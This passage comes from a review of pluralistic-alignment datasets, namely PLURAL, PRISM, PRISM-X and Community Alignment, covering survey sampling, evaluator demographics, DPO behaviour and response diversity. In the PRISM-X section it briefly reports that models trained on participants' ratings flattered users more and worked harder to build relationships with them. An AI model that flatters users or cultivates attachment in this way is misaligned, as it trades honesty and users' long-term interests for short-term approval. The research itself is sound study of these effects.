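| PLURAL, about 5,000 triplets | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| PLURAL, all Indian triplets | 0.943 | −27.7% |

This is the best evidence that the survey adds information that language models cannot generate on their own. The gain was smaller on other base models, at 6.7% and 6.0% for two Qwen models trained on the Brazilian data.

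The Indian model was still almost twice as far from India's GLOBE profile as the five countries' profiles are from each other, which is 0.494 points on average. The five trained models were on average only 0.089 points apart, or 18% of the spread between the countries, so much of the improvement may come from a shift that all five models share. Scoring the Brazilian model against India's profile, and the Indian model against Brazil's, would help separate this shared shift from country-specific changes. Training only on the preferred responses kept up to 30% of the spread, so the training method accounts for some of the lost variation between countries.

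### Asking people in India, Brazil and Japan

The researchers also asked 176 people to judge responses without knowing which model had produced them. They recruited these evaluators on Prolific, a website for paid studies, and paid them $8 an hour. Prolific had too few participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Each evaluator saw ten dilemmas from a pool of 36, chosen because the two models' automated scores differed most on them, and picked the response "more typical of values commonly held" in their country.

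| PLURAL model compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 72% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
| Community Alignment model | 62% | 52% | not tested | 57% |

The percentages are estimated chances that an evaluator picked the PLURAL model. Neither result for Brazil was statistically significant, nor was the overall advantage over Community Alignment. Choosing the dilemmas with the widest gaps made differences easier to see, so the advantage might be smaller in ordinary use.

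The evaluators were a much narrower group than the survey respondents. Of the 68 Indian evaluators, 53 were men and 52 were under 30, and no evaluator in India or Brazil was 60 or older. Agarwal and colleagues tried to limit the effect of this narrowness by asking about the country rather than the evaluators' own values. But members of a minority then had to report what they thought the majority believed. One Japanese evaluator wrote that Japanese society emphasizes harmony, while they personally cared more about individual expression. Evaluators also reported which response fitted their own values, but the paper's analysis leaves those answers out.

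### What happens to a minority answer

A minority's answers enter PLURAL in proportion to the minority's share of the sample, but DPO does not have to reproduce that share. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer response A to response B. In the idealized case where training fits these preferences perfectly, the model's odds of giving A are

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

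where $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\beta$ controls how closely the new model has to stay to it. The team set $\beta$ to 0.1. If the original model gave A and B equally often and 60% of people prefer A, the odds become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. The model gives the majority's response about 98% of the time. It would reproduce the 60/40 split only if $\beta$ were 1.

The real models will be less extreme, since the team trained on the data only once and each triplet contains different text. The error measure would not detect the problem anyway, because it compares averages, so a model that always gave middling answers could match a deeply divided country perfectly.

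A model could learn some minority answers if the prompt shows who is asking. In the sample the researchers read, 78% of triplets mentioned demographic details, so a model could learn to give different advice to a young city-dweller and an elderly farmer. A user who gives no such details would still tend to get the majority's answer. Including them may lead the model to give advice based on a stereotype.

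Matching a country's values more closely can harm marginalized groups. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that if a respondent thinks men have more right to jobs than women, the pipeline generates arguments for that view. A woman seeking career advice in a country where most people hold that view might be better off with the unsteered model. However, the trained models changed little on GLOBE's measure of gender equality, possibly because earlier safety training limited the change.

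The researchers do not claim that one model per country is the right use of the data, and other methods could treat minorities differently. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* that training which preserved disagreement between raters reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes. That result concerns toxicity, not national values, but it suggests that keeping minority judgments need not make a model less safe. For testing, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes MPTA, a resource that turns records from the same surveys into detailed personas and reveals gaps between subgroups that overall scores hide.

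### Reaching more people, but not asking them

PLURAL's main advantage is that it includes people who would probably never rate chatbot responses online. One of its two full examples comes from an Indian man over 60 who had not finished primary school. World Values Survey interviewers also record whether a respondent can read. PLURAL includes 100 people each from Malaysia and Zimbabwe, the two countries where the team could not find enough evaluators.

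The World Values Survey has gaps of its own. It required translations only into languages that at least 15% of a country's population speak, so speakers of smaller languages may have had to answer in a second language or not at all. Japan's survey ran by post and online, and Malaysia's was partly online, so not everyone had an interviewer to help. Interviewers record sex by observation, which makes it impossible to identify transgender respondents.

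The drawback is that language models determine what each answer means in practice. They generate the situation and the arguments on both sides, on the assumption that the respondent wants a chatbot to argue for one of them. The Brazilian woman might have preferred a response that explained the risks of striking and left the decision to the worker, but the instructions ruled that out. Survey values may also be a poor guide to which chatbot responses people prefer. The models that write the scenarios may have the same Western bias that the survey data is meant to correct, and writing everything in English does not reduce that risk.

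Respondents did not agree to this use either. The questionnaire's rules require interviewers to tell people that their answers "will be used in a generalized format only". Writing first-person requests from one person's record may not keep that promise.

Agarwal and colleagues could test the biggest assumption fairly cheaply by showing a few hundred triplets to people with similar profiles and survey answers and asking which response they prefer. In places like Zimbabwe, they would probably need to send interviewers, because the online panel there was too small even to evaluate the finished models.

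## PRISM: conversations rated by people born in 75 countries

PRISM, an earlier dataset than PLURAL, contains people's own ratings of real responses, whereas PLURAL uses language models to guess which responses a survey respondent would like. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,500 people, most of whom then talked to language models and scored the responses. The researchers linked every score to the rater's profile. The project's stated aim is to correct for the narrow, unrepresentative groups of online workers who supplied early human feedback. The team collected the data in late 2023, so the rankings of particular models are out of date, but the results on sampling still matter.

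### What participants did

All participants came from Prolific, the website where the PLURAL team later found its evaluators. Participants had to be fluent in English and use a laptop or desktop computer, which excluded people who go online only by phone. The task paid £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average.

PRISM began with a survey in which participants gave basic demographic facts, described their values in a few sentences and wrote instructions for how an AI should behave. They described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, because no fixed list works in every country. This produced 264 different descriptions of ethnicity and 137 of religion, which the researchers sorted into broader groups.

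Participants also rated how important various qualities are in a language model. Most agreed that responses should be factual, fluent and helpful (averages of 86 to 89 out of 100). They disagreed much more about whether a model needs to reflect their values (average 54, standard deviation 26). In free-text comments, one person wanted a model that was sensitive to Indigenous views, and another one that reflected Western cultural norms.

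After the survey, 1,396 people went on to the conversations. The researchers asked each of them for six: two about anything, two about something important to them or their values, and two about something that people in their community or country disagree on. Each conversation went as follows:

1. The participant wrote an opening message.
2. Up to four models, picked at random from 21, responded without being named.
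3. The participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not display it.
4. The highest-rated model continued the conversation, giving two responses at each turn for the participant to rate.

PRISM contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored responses. Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave participants no guidelines on what makes a good response. Participants scored responses on a slider, which records how strongly they prefer a response, unlike a choice between A and B. But one person's 80 may be another person's 60, so averages across people are hard to interpret. Kirk and colleagues also could not rule out that some participants gave a bad model a high score because it would be more interesting to keep talking to.

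In Coyne's terms, these people supplied evidence but had no authority. Kirk and colleagues call the participation "thin" because they could not give participants any power over the models that companies release.

### Two ways into the sample

For the United States and the United Kingdom, Prolific offered samples matched to simplified census figures on age, ethnicity and gender. The team requested 300 people in each country but got 386 in the US and 341 in the UK, because cyberattacks interrupted some sessions and Prolific refilled those places before the original participants came back.

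These are quota samples that match each trait separately, so a combination such as Asian women aged 45 to 54 can be missing. Compared with census data, the American sample had too many white and middle-aged people. The researchers built a better-matched subset by leaving some participants out, but this cut the samples to 230 Americans and 243 Britons, and some groups were still off by up to about 7 percentage points. The American subset still had too many white people, and the British one had too few people over 65. Kirk and colleagues point out that a smaller sample is also less likely to be representative on traits that nobody matched.

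Outside the US and UK, the PRISM team set up separate studies by country and tried to give each region a similar number of places. The paper reports 33 country studies, but its recruitment table shows that this count includes the US and UK samples and one pooled study for Asia. The other 30 each covered a single country, 23 of them in Europe. The quotas kept countries with many eligible workers from dominating the sample. Portugal had 3,284 eligible workers and supplied 7 participants, while New Zealand had 389 and supplied 77. The team also balanced most of these studies by gender.

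However, quotas cannot add participants from places where Prolific has no workers. To be eligible, workers had to live in the country where they were born, and about 69% of those eligible were in the US or the UK. All 6,584 eligible workers in Africa were in South Africa, and Asia, excluding Israel, had 32 eligible workers.

| Region of birth | Participants | Largest countries of birth |
|---|---|---|
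| United States | 338 | |
| Europe, except the UK | 313 | Spain (19) |
| United Kingdom | 292 | |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 146 | Mexico (69), Chile (63) |
| Australia and New Zealand | 129 | Australia (65), New Zealand (64) |
| Africa | 118 | South Africa (91), Nigeria (19) |
| Asia, except the Middle East | 60 | India, Japan and South Korea (9 each) |
| Middle East | 50 | Israel (47) |
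| Canada | 50 | |
| Other Oceania or not stated | 4 | Tonga (1) |

The figure of 75 countries makes the sample sound broader than it is. Despite the screening, 179 participants said in the survey that they lived outside their country of birth, and they account for much of the variety. Forty of the birth countries had no participants living in them, and 23 supplied only one person each. Nobody in the sample lived in India, China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria or Brazil, which are six of the world's seven most populous countries. (The full lists name only 74 countries of birth and 37 of residence, so the published totals of 75 and 38 seem to count "prefer not to say" as a country.)

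Kirk and colleagues say that the sample leans white, Western and educated. About 65% of participants were white, 59% had a university degree and 51% were not religious. Only 31 of the 1,500 were Muslim, although about a quarter of the world's population is. The sample is still a large improvement on that of Anthropic's HH dataset, whose annotators were all based in the United States. Because each rating comes with the rater's profile, other researchers can remove some of the American and British participants or study a group separately.

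### What different people talked about

PRISM includes three case studies of its data. The first examined whether different people raise different subjects. Software sorted the opening messages into 22 topics by meaning, leaving about 30% unsorted. The study then estimated how much each demographic trait changed the chance of raising a topic, holding the other traits and the type of conversation constant.

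About 11% of the demographic estimates were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men. Older people asked about elections and travel more than younger people, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from almost every other region.

Still, the traits and the type of conversation together explained only about 3% of the variation in whether someone raised a given topic. People from different backgrounds often asked the same thing. In one cluster of near-identical messages, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Within clusters like this, people still disagreed about the responses.

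PRISM's regional labels can be misleading. Participants from the Middle East were especially likely to discuss the Israel–Palestine conflict, but 94% of them were born in Israel, and data collection began less than two months after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, so the result describes Israelis at that moment much better than the Middle East as a whole.

Letting people choose their own subjects brought in local issues that a questionnaire written in Oxford might have missed. Participants discussed New Zealand's Treaty of Waitangi, on which Māori rights rest, and Australia's 2023 referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament. But these messages did not necessarily come from Indigenous people. One participant wrote that Aboriginal people do not deserve rights and gave this as the reason for voting No. Only eight people in the whole dataset described themselves in a way that the researchers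 classed as Indigenous, so at most a handful of the Australian participants were Indigenous.

### How far do rankings change by region?

The second case study ranked the 21 models and checked whether the ranking depended on who rated them. The team used a balanced subset of 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people so that the type of conversation would not distort the ranking. They treated each opening turn as a set of pairwise comparisons between the models that responded, and counted close scores as ties.

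To turn the contests into a ranking, they used a method related to PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. Imagine someone wandering from model to model, who tends to move to models that beat the current one. The share of time spent at model $j$ is its score, $\pi_j$:

$$\pi_j=\sum_i \pi_i P_{ij}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the chance of moving from model $i$ to model $j$, which is higher when $j$ won more of their contests. A model therefore gains more from beating a strong opponent than from beating a weak one.

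Over the whole subset, Command, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, came first, and GPT-4 Turbo came fifth. The team then recalculated the ranking for each region of birth. Kirk and colleagues highlight three of the shifts:

| Model | Overall rank | Region | Rank in that region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 14 | Africa | 7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 | Asia | 14 |
| PaLM 2 | 2 | United States | 6 |

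The large shifts in Africa and Asia may be mostly noise. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 people at random from the whole subset, the top ten models became hard to tell apart. Africa had 118 participants and Asia only 60, before the researchers removed those without a balanced set of conversations.

The regional data is thin. If African participants made it into the balanced subset at the same rate as everyone else, about 98 of them supplied about 525 conversations. With four of the 21 models responding each time, any two models would have been compared only about 15 times. If people liked the two equally, one could easily win anywhere from 4 to 11 of those comparisons by chance. In Asia, there would have been about eight comparisons. The ranking combines many pairs, so it is steadier than the result for any one pair. But models in the middle of the table have similar scores, and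 a small change can move one several places. The weakest model, Flan-T5-XXL, never moved up more than one place in any region, which fits this explanation.

Drawing many random groups of 98 people from the whole sample would show how often Mistral 7B moves seven places by chance. If it often does, chance alone could explain the African result.

Even if the shift is real, it mainly describes South Africans who work on Prolific, and it may have nothing to do with values. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects and worse in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern, so a region's ranking could differ because its people raise different topics. Participants also gave higher scores to longer responses and to those that ended with a question, and lower scores to refusals, although style and refusals together explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

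Small regional samples can still reveal very large differences, suggest what to test next and bring up subjects that nobody thought to ask about. They can't reliably rank closely matched models or represent a continent. The broader conclusion, that a ranking depends on who is asked and what they talk about, is better supported. When Kirk and colleagues applied their method to data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models, OpenAI's GPT models ranked much higher than they had in PRISM. However, Chatbot Arena has different participants and more coding and other practical tasks, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the sample.

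### Who picks the model and who has to use it

For the third case study, the researchers asked what happens when one group chooses a model that other people then have to use. They ran this experiment on both the American and British samples, and the results below are for the United States. It worked like this:

1. **Draw a group.** The researchers drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from the representative sample, or 100 people who were all male, all white or all aged 45 and over.
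2. **Let the group pick.** The group's choice was the model with the highest average rating among its members.
3. **Measure how others fare.** The researchers then checked how the chosen model did with the whole sample, and separately with people who were not male, not white or under 45. They call this "welfare" and measure it in two ways: the average rating people gave the model, and how often people rated it highest when it was one of the models responding to their opening message.
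4. **Repeat.** Different draws can lead to different models, so each way of drawing a group produces a whole range of welfare outcomes.

To compare these ranges, the team used first-order stochastic dominance. One method dominates another if, whatever level of welfare you set as a target, it is at least as likely to reach it, and for some target it is more likely. In symbols, method A dominates method B if

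$$F_A(t)\le F_B(t)\quad\text{for every } t$$

with a strict inequality for some $t$, where $F(t)$ is the chance that welfare turns out to be $t$ or lower.

Suppose there are three models, with welfare of 60, 65 and 70. Method A picks them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, and method B picks them 20%, 40% and 40% of the time. A dominates B because it more often picks a model with welfare of at least 65 (90% against 80%) and more often picks the model with welfare of 70 (60% against 40%). B can still pick a better model than A on a particular draw. If B instead picked the three models 5%, 55% and 40% of the time, neither method would dominate, because B would pick the worst model less often than A but would also pick the best model less often.

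Some results were expected. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model with lower welfare. Representative groups of 100 dominated all-male groups of 100 when the researchers measured welfare across the whole US sample. Drawing only from one group tended to make people outside it worse off.

For the US sample as a whole, having 100 white people choose appeared to dominate having a representative group of 100 choose, but it was worse for non-white people.

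An invented example shows how leaving people out can improve the average. Suppose a population is 70% white. On average, white people rate model A 5 points higher than model B, and everyone else rates B 5 points higher than A. Across the population, A is ahead by $0.7\times5-0.3\times5=2$ points. Within each group, the gap between a person's ratings of the two models has a standard deviation of 25 points.

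| Who chooses | Chance of picking A | Chance of picking B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 representative people | 78% | 22% |
| 100 white people | 98% | 2% |
| 1,000 representative people | 99% | 1% |

Model A is better for the population on average, and a group of 100 white people nearly always picks it because their preference for it is clearer. The representative group has a smaller average preference to detect, so it more often picks the wrong model. The minority gets the model it prefers only when that happens. A larger representative sample removes these mistakes and leaves the minority about as badly off as if only white people had chosen. The real ratings may not work this way, but in this example the minority loses because everyone has to use the model with the highest average rating, however well the raters are sampled.

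There are reasons to be cautious about the real result. Even after the researchers corrected it, the US sample that stood in for the population was whiter than the country. The people choosing also came from the same few hundred people whose ratings measured the outcome, so the result wasn't tested on new data. Kirk and colleagues say only that the white groups "appear" to dominate. The evidence that a good average can hide a worse outcome for a minority is stronger than the evidence that all-white groups choose better for Americans overall.

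PRISM also found that whichever model a developer picked, most people would have preferred one of the other responses they saw. Even the most successful model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being someone's top choice when it appeared alongside three others. That is still well above the 25% expected if all four were equally popular, and it does not mean that most people disliked the model. Across the whole dataset, Command won 71% of its head-to-head comparisons on average.

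### Training on PRISM and asking the participants again

Researchers now often use PRISM to study disagreement between users. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind the method, uses it as the main example dataset because PRISM's profiles let researchers study differences between people instead of removing them as noise.

The most ambitious reuse comes from Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, who brought back 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, about two years later. They wanted to know whether people prefer a model trained on their own ratings. Each participant talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which:

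- **The original model**, Llama 3.1 8B, with no extra training.
- **A prompted model**, which received a description of the participant along with each message.
- **A pooled model**, trained with DPO on the preferences of all PRISM participants together.
- **A personalised model**, which trained on the same data and also learned a numerical code for each participant.

The personal code is a mixture of components that all users share:

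$$e_i = V w_i$$

$V$ holds the shared components, and $w_i$ gives the weight of each component for participant $i$. Sharing the components lets the model learn something about a person from a few dozen ratings, because it also uses what it learned from everyone else. The software attaches the code to the start of that person's messages.

Participants preferred both trained models to the original and prompted ones, but the personalised model was only slightly ahead of the pooled one. This suggests that a modest amount of varied feedback can produce a model that a varied group of people likes. It doesn't show that the variety was the reason, because none of the four models was trained on the same amount of feedback from a narrow group, such as American workers. The models were also judged by the same people whose ratings had been used for training. An average over 530 people could also hide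 larger benefits of personalisation for those with unusual preferences.

As a side effect, models trained on these ratings wrote longer responses, flattered users more and tried harder to build a relationship with them. People reward this behavior in a short test, but Kirk and colleagues worry about its long-term effects. A more diverse sample does not solve this problem if people in many countries share a weakness for flattery.

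The researchers also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in roughly the right order overall. However, they predicted individual judgments much less accurately than the participants' own consistency would allow, and they were far more alike than real people. These weaknesses are a concern for projects such as PLURAL.

Agarwal and colleagues did not use PRISM as a comparison for PLURAL, partly because it leans heavily towards Western countries and partly because it is too small to train a model for each country. Outside the US and the UK, no more than 91 participants were born in any one country. They account for roughly 500 conversations, whereas PLURAL has around 18,000 training examples per country. Agarwal and colleagues also cite Zhang and colleagues, who found that PRISM's candidate responses are too alike in the values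 they express. Kirk and colleagues had warned of a related limit in 2024. Developers had already trained many of the 21 models to follow particular norms, so participants could choose only between the kinds of response those models produced.

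## Community Alignment: matched samples in five countries

Zhang and colleagues, a team mostly at Meta, tried to widen the range of responses that people choose from, as well as the range of people. They ran a survey and separately collected training data, released as Community Alignment, in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Only the survey has the large matched sample. The training data comes from a smaller group of hired annotators, who were younger and much better educated than most people in their countries.

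| | Survey | Community Alignment dataset |
|---|---|---|
| People | 15,000 (3,000 per country) | 3,603 |
| Recruiter | YouGov, a polling company | A data-labelling company |
| Matched traits | Age, gender, education and region, plus race in the US | Age, gender and ethnicity, in subsets totalling 2,215 people |
| Task | 20 of 60 fixed prompts | Fixed prompts and the annotator's own, with a median of 26 conversations |
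| Main use | Comparing people with models | 233,319 comparisons for training and testing models |

### The survey: large differences within countries

The survey's prompts were everyday requests, such as a summary of the events of 2020 or help choosing electronics for a niece. For each prompt, participants chose their favorite of four short responses written by Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One was the model's default response. For the others, the researchers told the model to vary its responses along a value dimension, then picked one from each end and a "balanced" one. For example, when a prompt asked for ideas for redecorating a living room, the self-expression response emphasized personal style, while the survival response emphasized practicality and durability.

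The team chose the dimensions after a smaller study with about 200 people per country on Remesh, a platform where participants can write responses and vote on each other's. The samples were not representative, but participants could raise values that the researchers had not listed. The two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions distinguished people's preferences best, so the team used them for 70% of the survey's response sets. The rest concerned either gender roles or individualism and collectivism.

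The researchers scored each person on the first axis by averaging their choices, counting a secular-rational response as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional one as 0. They did the same for self-expression and survival. In every country, the scores centred on "balanced" but spread widely, with a substantial share of people in each quarter of the chart.

The five countries looked very similar. The Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, which researchers derived from differences between societies, did not explain differences between countries on these prompts. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the prompts were everyday and non-political. The World Values Survey questions behind the dimensions ask about the importance of God, whether abortion and homosexuality are justifiable, and national pride, and people who disagree on these topics may well want the same everyday advice.

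This explanation is plausible, but the survey did not test it because it had no political prompts for comparison. The responses may also have been weak markers of the values. In an introduction to a paper on Wikipedia, for example, the "secular-rational" response praised the democratization of information and the "traditional" one praised the power of collaboration, but many religious people would choose the first. Under either explanation, adding a country to a dataset of everyday requests may not add a new set of preferences.

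The spread within countries is hard to interpret because the researchers excluded every case in which someone chose Llama's default response. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, French people 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. If the two dimensions had about equal numbers of prompts, each participant saw around seven on each. After the exclusions, an average American's position on a dimension would rest on about three choices.

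With so few choices, chance alone produces a wide spread of scores. Someone with no leaning who picks at random among the traditional, balanced and secular-rational responses three times has a 37% chance of scoring on the traditional side, a 37% chance of scoring on the secular side and a 26% chance of landing exactly in the middle. So the survey shows that people in the same country chose different responses, but the chart exaggerates how consistently individuals lean one way. Checking whether two halves of each person's choices agree would help separate lasting preferences from chance.

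The exclusions also hide the clearest difference between countries. Americans chose the default response far more often than Indians did. Random choice among the four options would select it 25% of the time. Perhaps Llama's usual way of responding suits Americans better, or the default read less naturally after translation. The default usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, so many participants had two options at that end and only one at the other, which gave the researchers a good reason to leave these choices out of the main analysis. When they included them, scores shifted towards self-expression, but many people in every country remained on the survival side.

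### Twenty-one models that lean the same way

The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 models, including versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models, and let them respond freely. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each response was more secular-rational, or more self-expressive, than the balanced response participants had seen. GPT-4o's judgments matched the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time on the responses they had labelled.

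In English, all 21 models, which date from 2025 or earlier, were almost entirely in the secular-rational and self-expression quarter of the chart. The researchers found that this matched only 41% of participants' scores. That figure describes which way people lean when an ordinary Llama response is unavailable. It does not mean that the other 59% disliked what the models produced, since Americans picked an ordinary Llama response most of the time. The comparison also makes people look more varied than models, because each model's average covers every prompt and each person's covers only a few. But noise cannot explain why every model leans in the same direction, and that shared lean matters most for collecting preferences.

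The researchers illustrate the problem with a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a response that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If a model has a chance $q$ of giving a spiritual response, then the chance that four independent responses include at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^4$$

With $q=0.05$, this is about 19%. In the other 81% of cases, religious annotators see four secular responses and have to choose the one with the best wording or the most sympathetic tone. The dataset records that choice, but not the preference they would most like to express. Recruiting more religious annotators would not help, and neither would drawing the four responses from different models if each model has the same 5% chance of giving a religious response.

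The actual figures were not much better than this invented one. When the researchers drew four responses at a time from leading chat models, 60% to 80% of the sets had no response expressing traditional values, and the same was true of survival values. Even if a sample matched a country perfectly, a large part of the population could still be left without a response that expressed what they wanted.

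Language made some difference. In French, Italian and Portuguese, most models stayed in the same quarter, but in Hindi some moved towards survival and traditional values. Llama 3.1 8B's English introduction to the Wikipedia paper mentioned inclusivity and civic engagement, while its Hindi one emphasized free access and saving time. Generating responses in several languages and translating them might therefore give more varied options, which Zhang and colleagues mention but did not test.

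### Negatively correlated sampling

Their own solution is *negatively correlated sampling*, in which including one kind of response makes a similar one less likely to appear in the same set. The usual method draws each response independently. Here, a single model writes all the responses together, instructed to make them "represent diverse values", so it can make each one different from those it has already written.

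In one example with GPT-4o, a user wrote that they were procrastinating and wanted to chat. Four independent responses all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. In the negatively correlated set, one response suggested that the user might need a break or some company, another offered to talk through the task, a third proposed trying five minutes of work, and the fourth defended slowing down as worthwhile in itself. An annotator who chooses among these reveals something about how they value work and leisure.

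To test whether this helps a model learn, the researchers took PRISM's opening prompts, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, and prepared three sets of responses. Llama 3.3 70B generated two sets, one with independent sampling and one with negatively correlated sampling. The third was PRISM's original set from 21 models. GPT-4o simulated an annotator who always prefers responses expressing one kind of value, such as traditional values. The researchers trained models on these choices and had GPT-4o compare them with the versions without this training.

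The table shows how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's responses closer to the target value. The model is Llama 3.1 8B, trained first on the preferred responses and then with DPO. A result of 50% means training changed nothing.

| Value to learn | One model, independent responses | 21 models (PRISM's responses) | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
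| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Using 21 models helped a little with traditional and survival values, but changing how a single model wrote its responses helped far more. This change even helped the model learn values it already tended to express, because a model cannot learn to prefer secular responses if the rejected ones are just as secular.

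The method did not always work. When the researchers showed Llama 3.1 8B ten example choices instead of training it, its responses moved away from survival values even with the new sampling (42.8%). The larger Llama model improved only slightly in some settings.

The experiment involved no humans: GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses and judged the results. Zhang and colleagues reply that the judge was the same in all three conditions, so its errors should not explain why one set of responses worked so much better. That is a fair defence of the comparison, but the experiment does not show how much that set would help with real annotators' preferences, which are far less consistent than those of a judge looking for one value.

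The instruction also relies on a language model to select the diverse values, so a group whose views are rare in the model's training data may still find no response that fits. Asked for advice on planning a wedding, the model might offer a traditional response and a modern one, but nothing useful to a couple whose families object to their marrying across castes. Letting annotators write their own response, as participants could in the Remesh study, would help.

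### How the annotators worked

For the dataset, annotators compared four responses at each turn of a conversation. In the first turn, three came from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth was Llama's default response. In later turns, all four came from negatively correlated sampling. The annotators began with prompts the researchers supplied and then, as in PRISM, wrote their own on subjects that mattered to them. The instructions were to rely on their own opinion and ignore what the company or other people might want.

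About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained their choices in 44% of them. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people chose between the same options, so researchers can see how they disagree. This was impossible in PRISM because each person wrote their own prompts.

However, the shared prompts avoid many subjects on which groups are likely to disagree. The researchers had Llama write the 1,146 English originals and told it to exclude politics, human and civil rights, hate speech, and physical and mental health. Annotators could raise these subjects in their own conversations, but then nobody else rated the same responses. Small groups are also hard to study with ten annotators. If a group makes up 5% of the annotators, ten drawn at random will include none of its members about 60% of the time.

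### Who the annotators were

All annotators needed some English, including those who rated responses in Hindi or Portuguese. The instructions were in English, and annotators had to write their explanations in English so that managers could check them. The researchers acknowledge that the data may not represent people in places where nobody speaks English.

The checks may have made this worse. The company removed more than 350 annotators who repeatedly failed tests of attention or quality, and one ground for removal was a series of poor explanations. A reviewer may find it hard to tell a careless annotator from one who is struggling to write in a second or third language.

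Community Alignment's targets for age, gender and education described people who use generative AI in each country, and only its ethnicity targets described the general population. Targeting users makes sense for a company that wants to serve them, but it leaves out people who do not use these systems, perhaps because the systems work badly for them.

Even these targets were hard to meet. The first round of collection ran from April 10 to May 5, 2025, and the July 2025 version of the paper reports 3,196 annotators. Only seven of the 434 annotators in France were 55 or older. Older people often struggled with the software and needed help by video call. Of the Indian annotators, 78% were men and 86% were aged 18 to 34.

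Education was the hardest trait to match. In that first version, 98% of Indian annotators had completed a post-secondary education, and only about 11 of the 1,034 had secondary schooling or less. The English requirement probably contributed, as did the tendency of online annotators to have more schooling. The pay, $28 to $90 an hour, was far above PRISM's, but the company set it partly by education level, so people with less schooling may have had less reason to take part.

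### The second wave and the balanced subsets

The researchers ran a second round from September 19 to October 7, 2025 to reduce these imbalances. It brought the total to 3,603 people and improved the Indian sample, which was still 69% male and 74% aged 18 to 34.

They also built *balanced subsets*, which leave out some annotators to bring the rest closer to the targets on age, gender and ethnicity. They chose whom to keep with an algorithm that other researchers had designed for selecting citizens' assemblies. After the first round, they could build these subsets only for the US, India and Brazil, with 1,100 people in total, because France and Italy had too few older annotators. After the second, they had subsets for all five countries, with 2,215 people in total.

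The researchers avoid calling these subsets representative, partly because they could not match education. In the first Indian subset, 96% of people had still completed post-secondary education. The balancing did not correct for politics either. In the first American subset, 37% of people described themselves as left-leaning and 17% as right-leaning, a slightly larger gap than before balancing.

The first American and Indian subsets came within about 5 percentage points of their targets on age, gender and ethnicity. That is a modest error for large groups such as women or young people, but a subset could meet the same standard without including anyone from a group that makes up 2% of the population.

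### What "ethnicity" meant in each country

The researchers asked about ethnicity in all five countries, but the categories have little in common:

| Country | Categories |
|---|---|
| United States | White, Black or African American, Asian, Hispanic or Latino, other |
| Brazil | White, brown or mixed, Black, yellow, Indigenous |
| India | Indo-Aryan, Dravidian, other |
| France | Non-immigrant, immigrant |
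| Italy | Italian, foreign national |

Brazil's categories follow its census and do name marginalized groups. But Indigenous people were 0.3% of the 703 Brazilian annotators, or about two people. The first round also had about two, out of 613, so the second round seems to have added none. Two people cannot represent the hundreds of Indigenous peoples in Brazil, and given the English requirement, they were probably not typical even of their own communities.

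In India, "Indo-Aryan" and "Dravidian" name language families. They roughly separate the north from the south, but other divisions affect a person's standing more. A Dalit, whose community other Hindus historically treated as untouchable, and a Brahmin, from the top of the traditional hierarchy, are both Indo-Aryan if they come from Hindi-speaking families. So is a Muslim who speaks Urdu. Many Adivasis, India's Indigenous peoples, speak languages from neither family and would presumably fall under "other", while the rest would be counted in the two large categories without being identified as Adivasi.

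Zhang and colleagues say they used stand-ins such as language and immigration status because India, France and Italy have little or no official data on ethnicity. This is a serious obstacle in France, where the census does not ask about race or religion. The explanation is less convincing for India, where the 2011 census counted 16.6% of the population as Scheduled Castes (the official category for most Dalits), 8.6% as Scheduled Tribes and 14.2% as Muslims. The team could have used these figures as targets. Caste is a sensitive subject, and some people might have refused to answer questions about it, but other AI researchers have studied it directly, and a voluntary question would at least have shown whether the sample included many Dalits.

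France's two categories, immigrant and non-immigrant, are based on birthplace and nationality at birth. A Belgian banker and a refugee from Mali both count as immigrants. The refugee's French-born daughter counts as a non-immigrant, even though she may face the same discrimination as her father. Italy's division by citizenship similarly groups Italian Roma with all other Italians.

The dataset records age, gender, ethnicity, education and political leaning, but not religion, caste, disability or sexuality. An annotator might mention being Muslim or gay in a conversation, but researchers cannot reliably compare groups using chance remarks. Without this information, they also cannot correct the sample by, for example, giving more weight to Muslim annotators in France.

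### PALMs: one model per country

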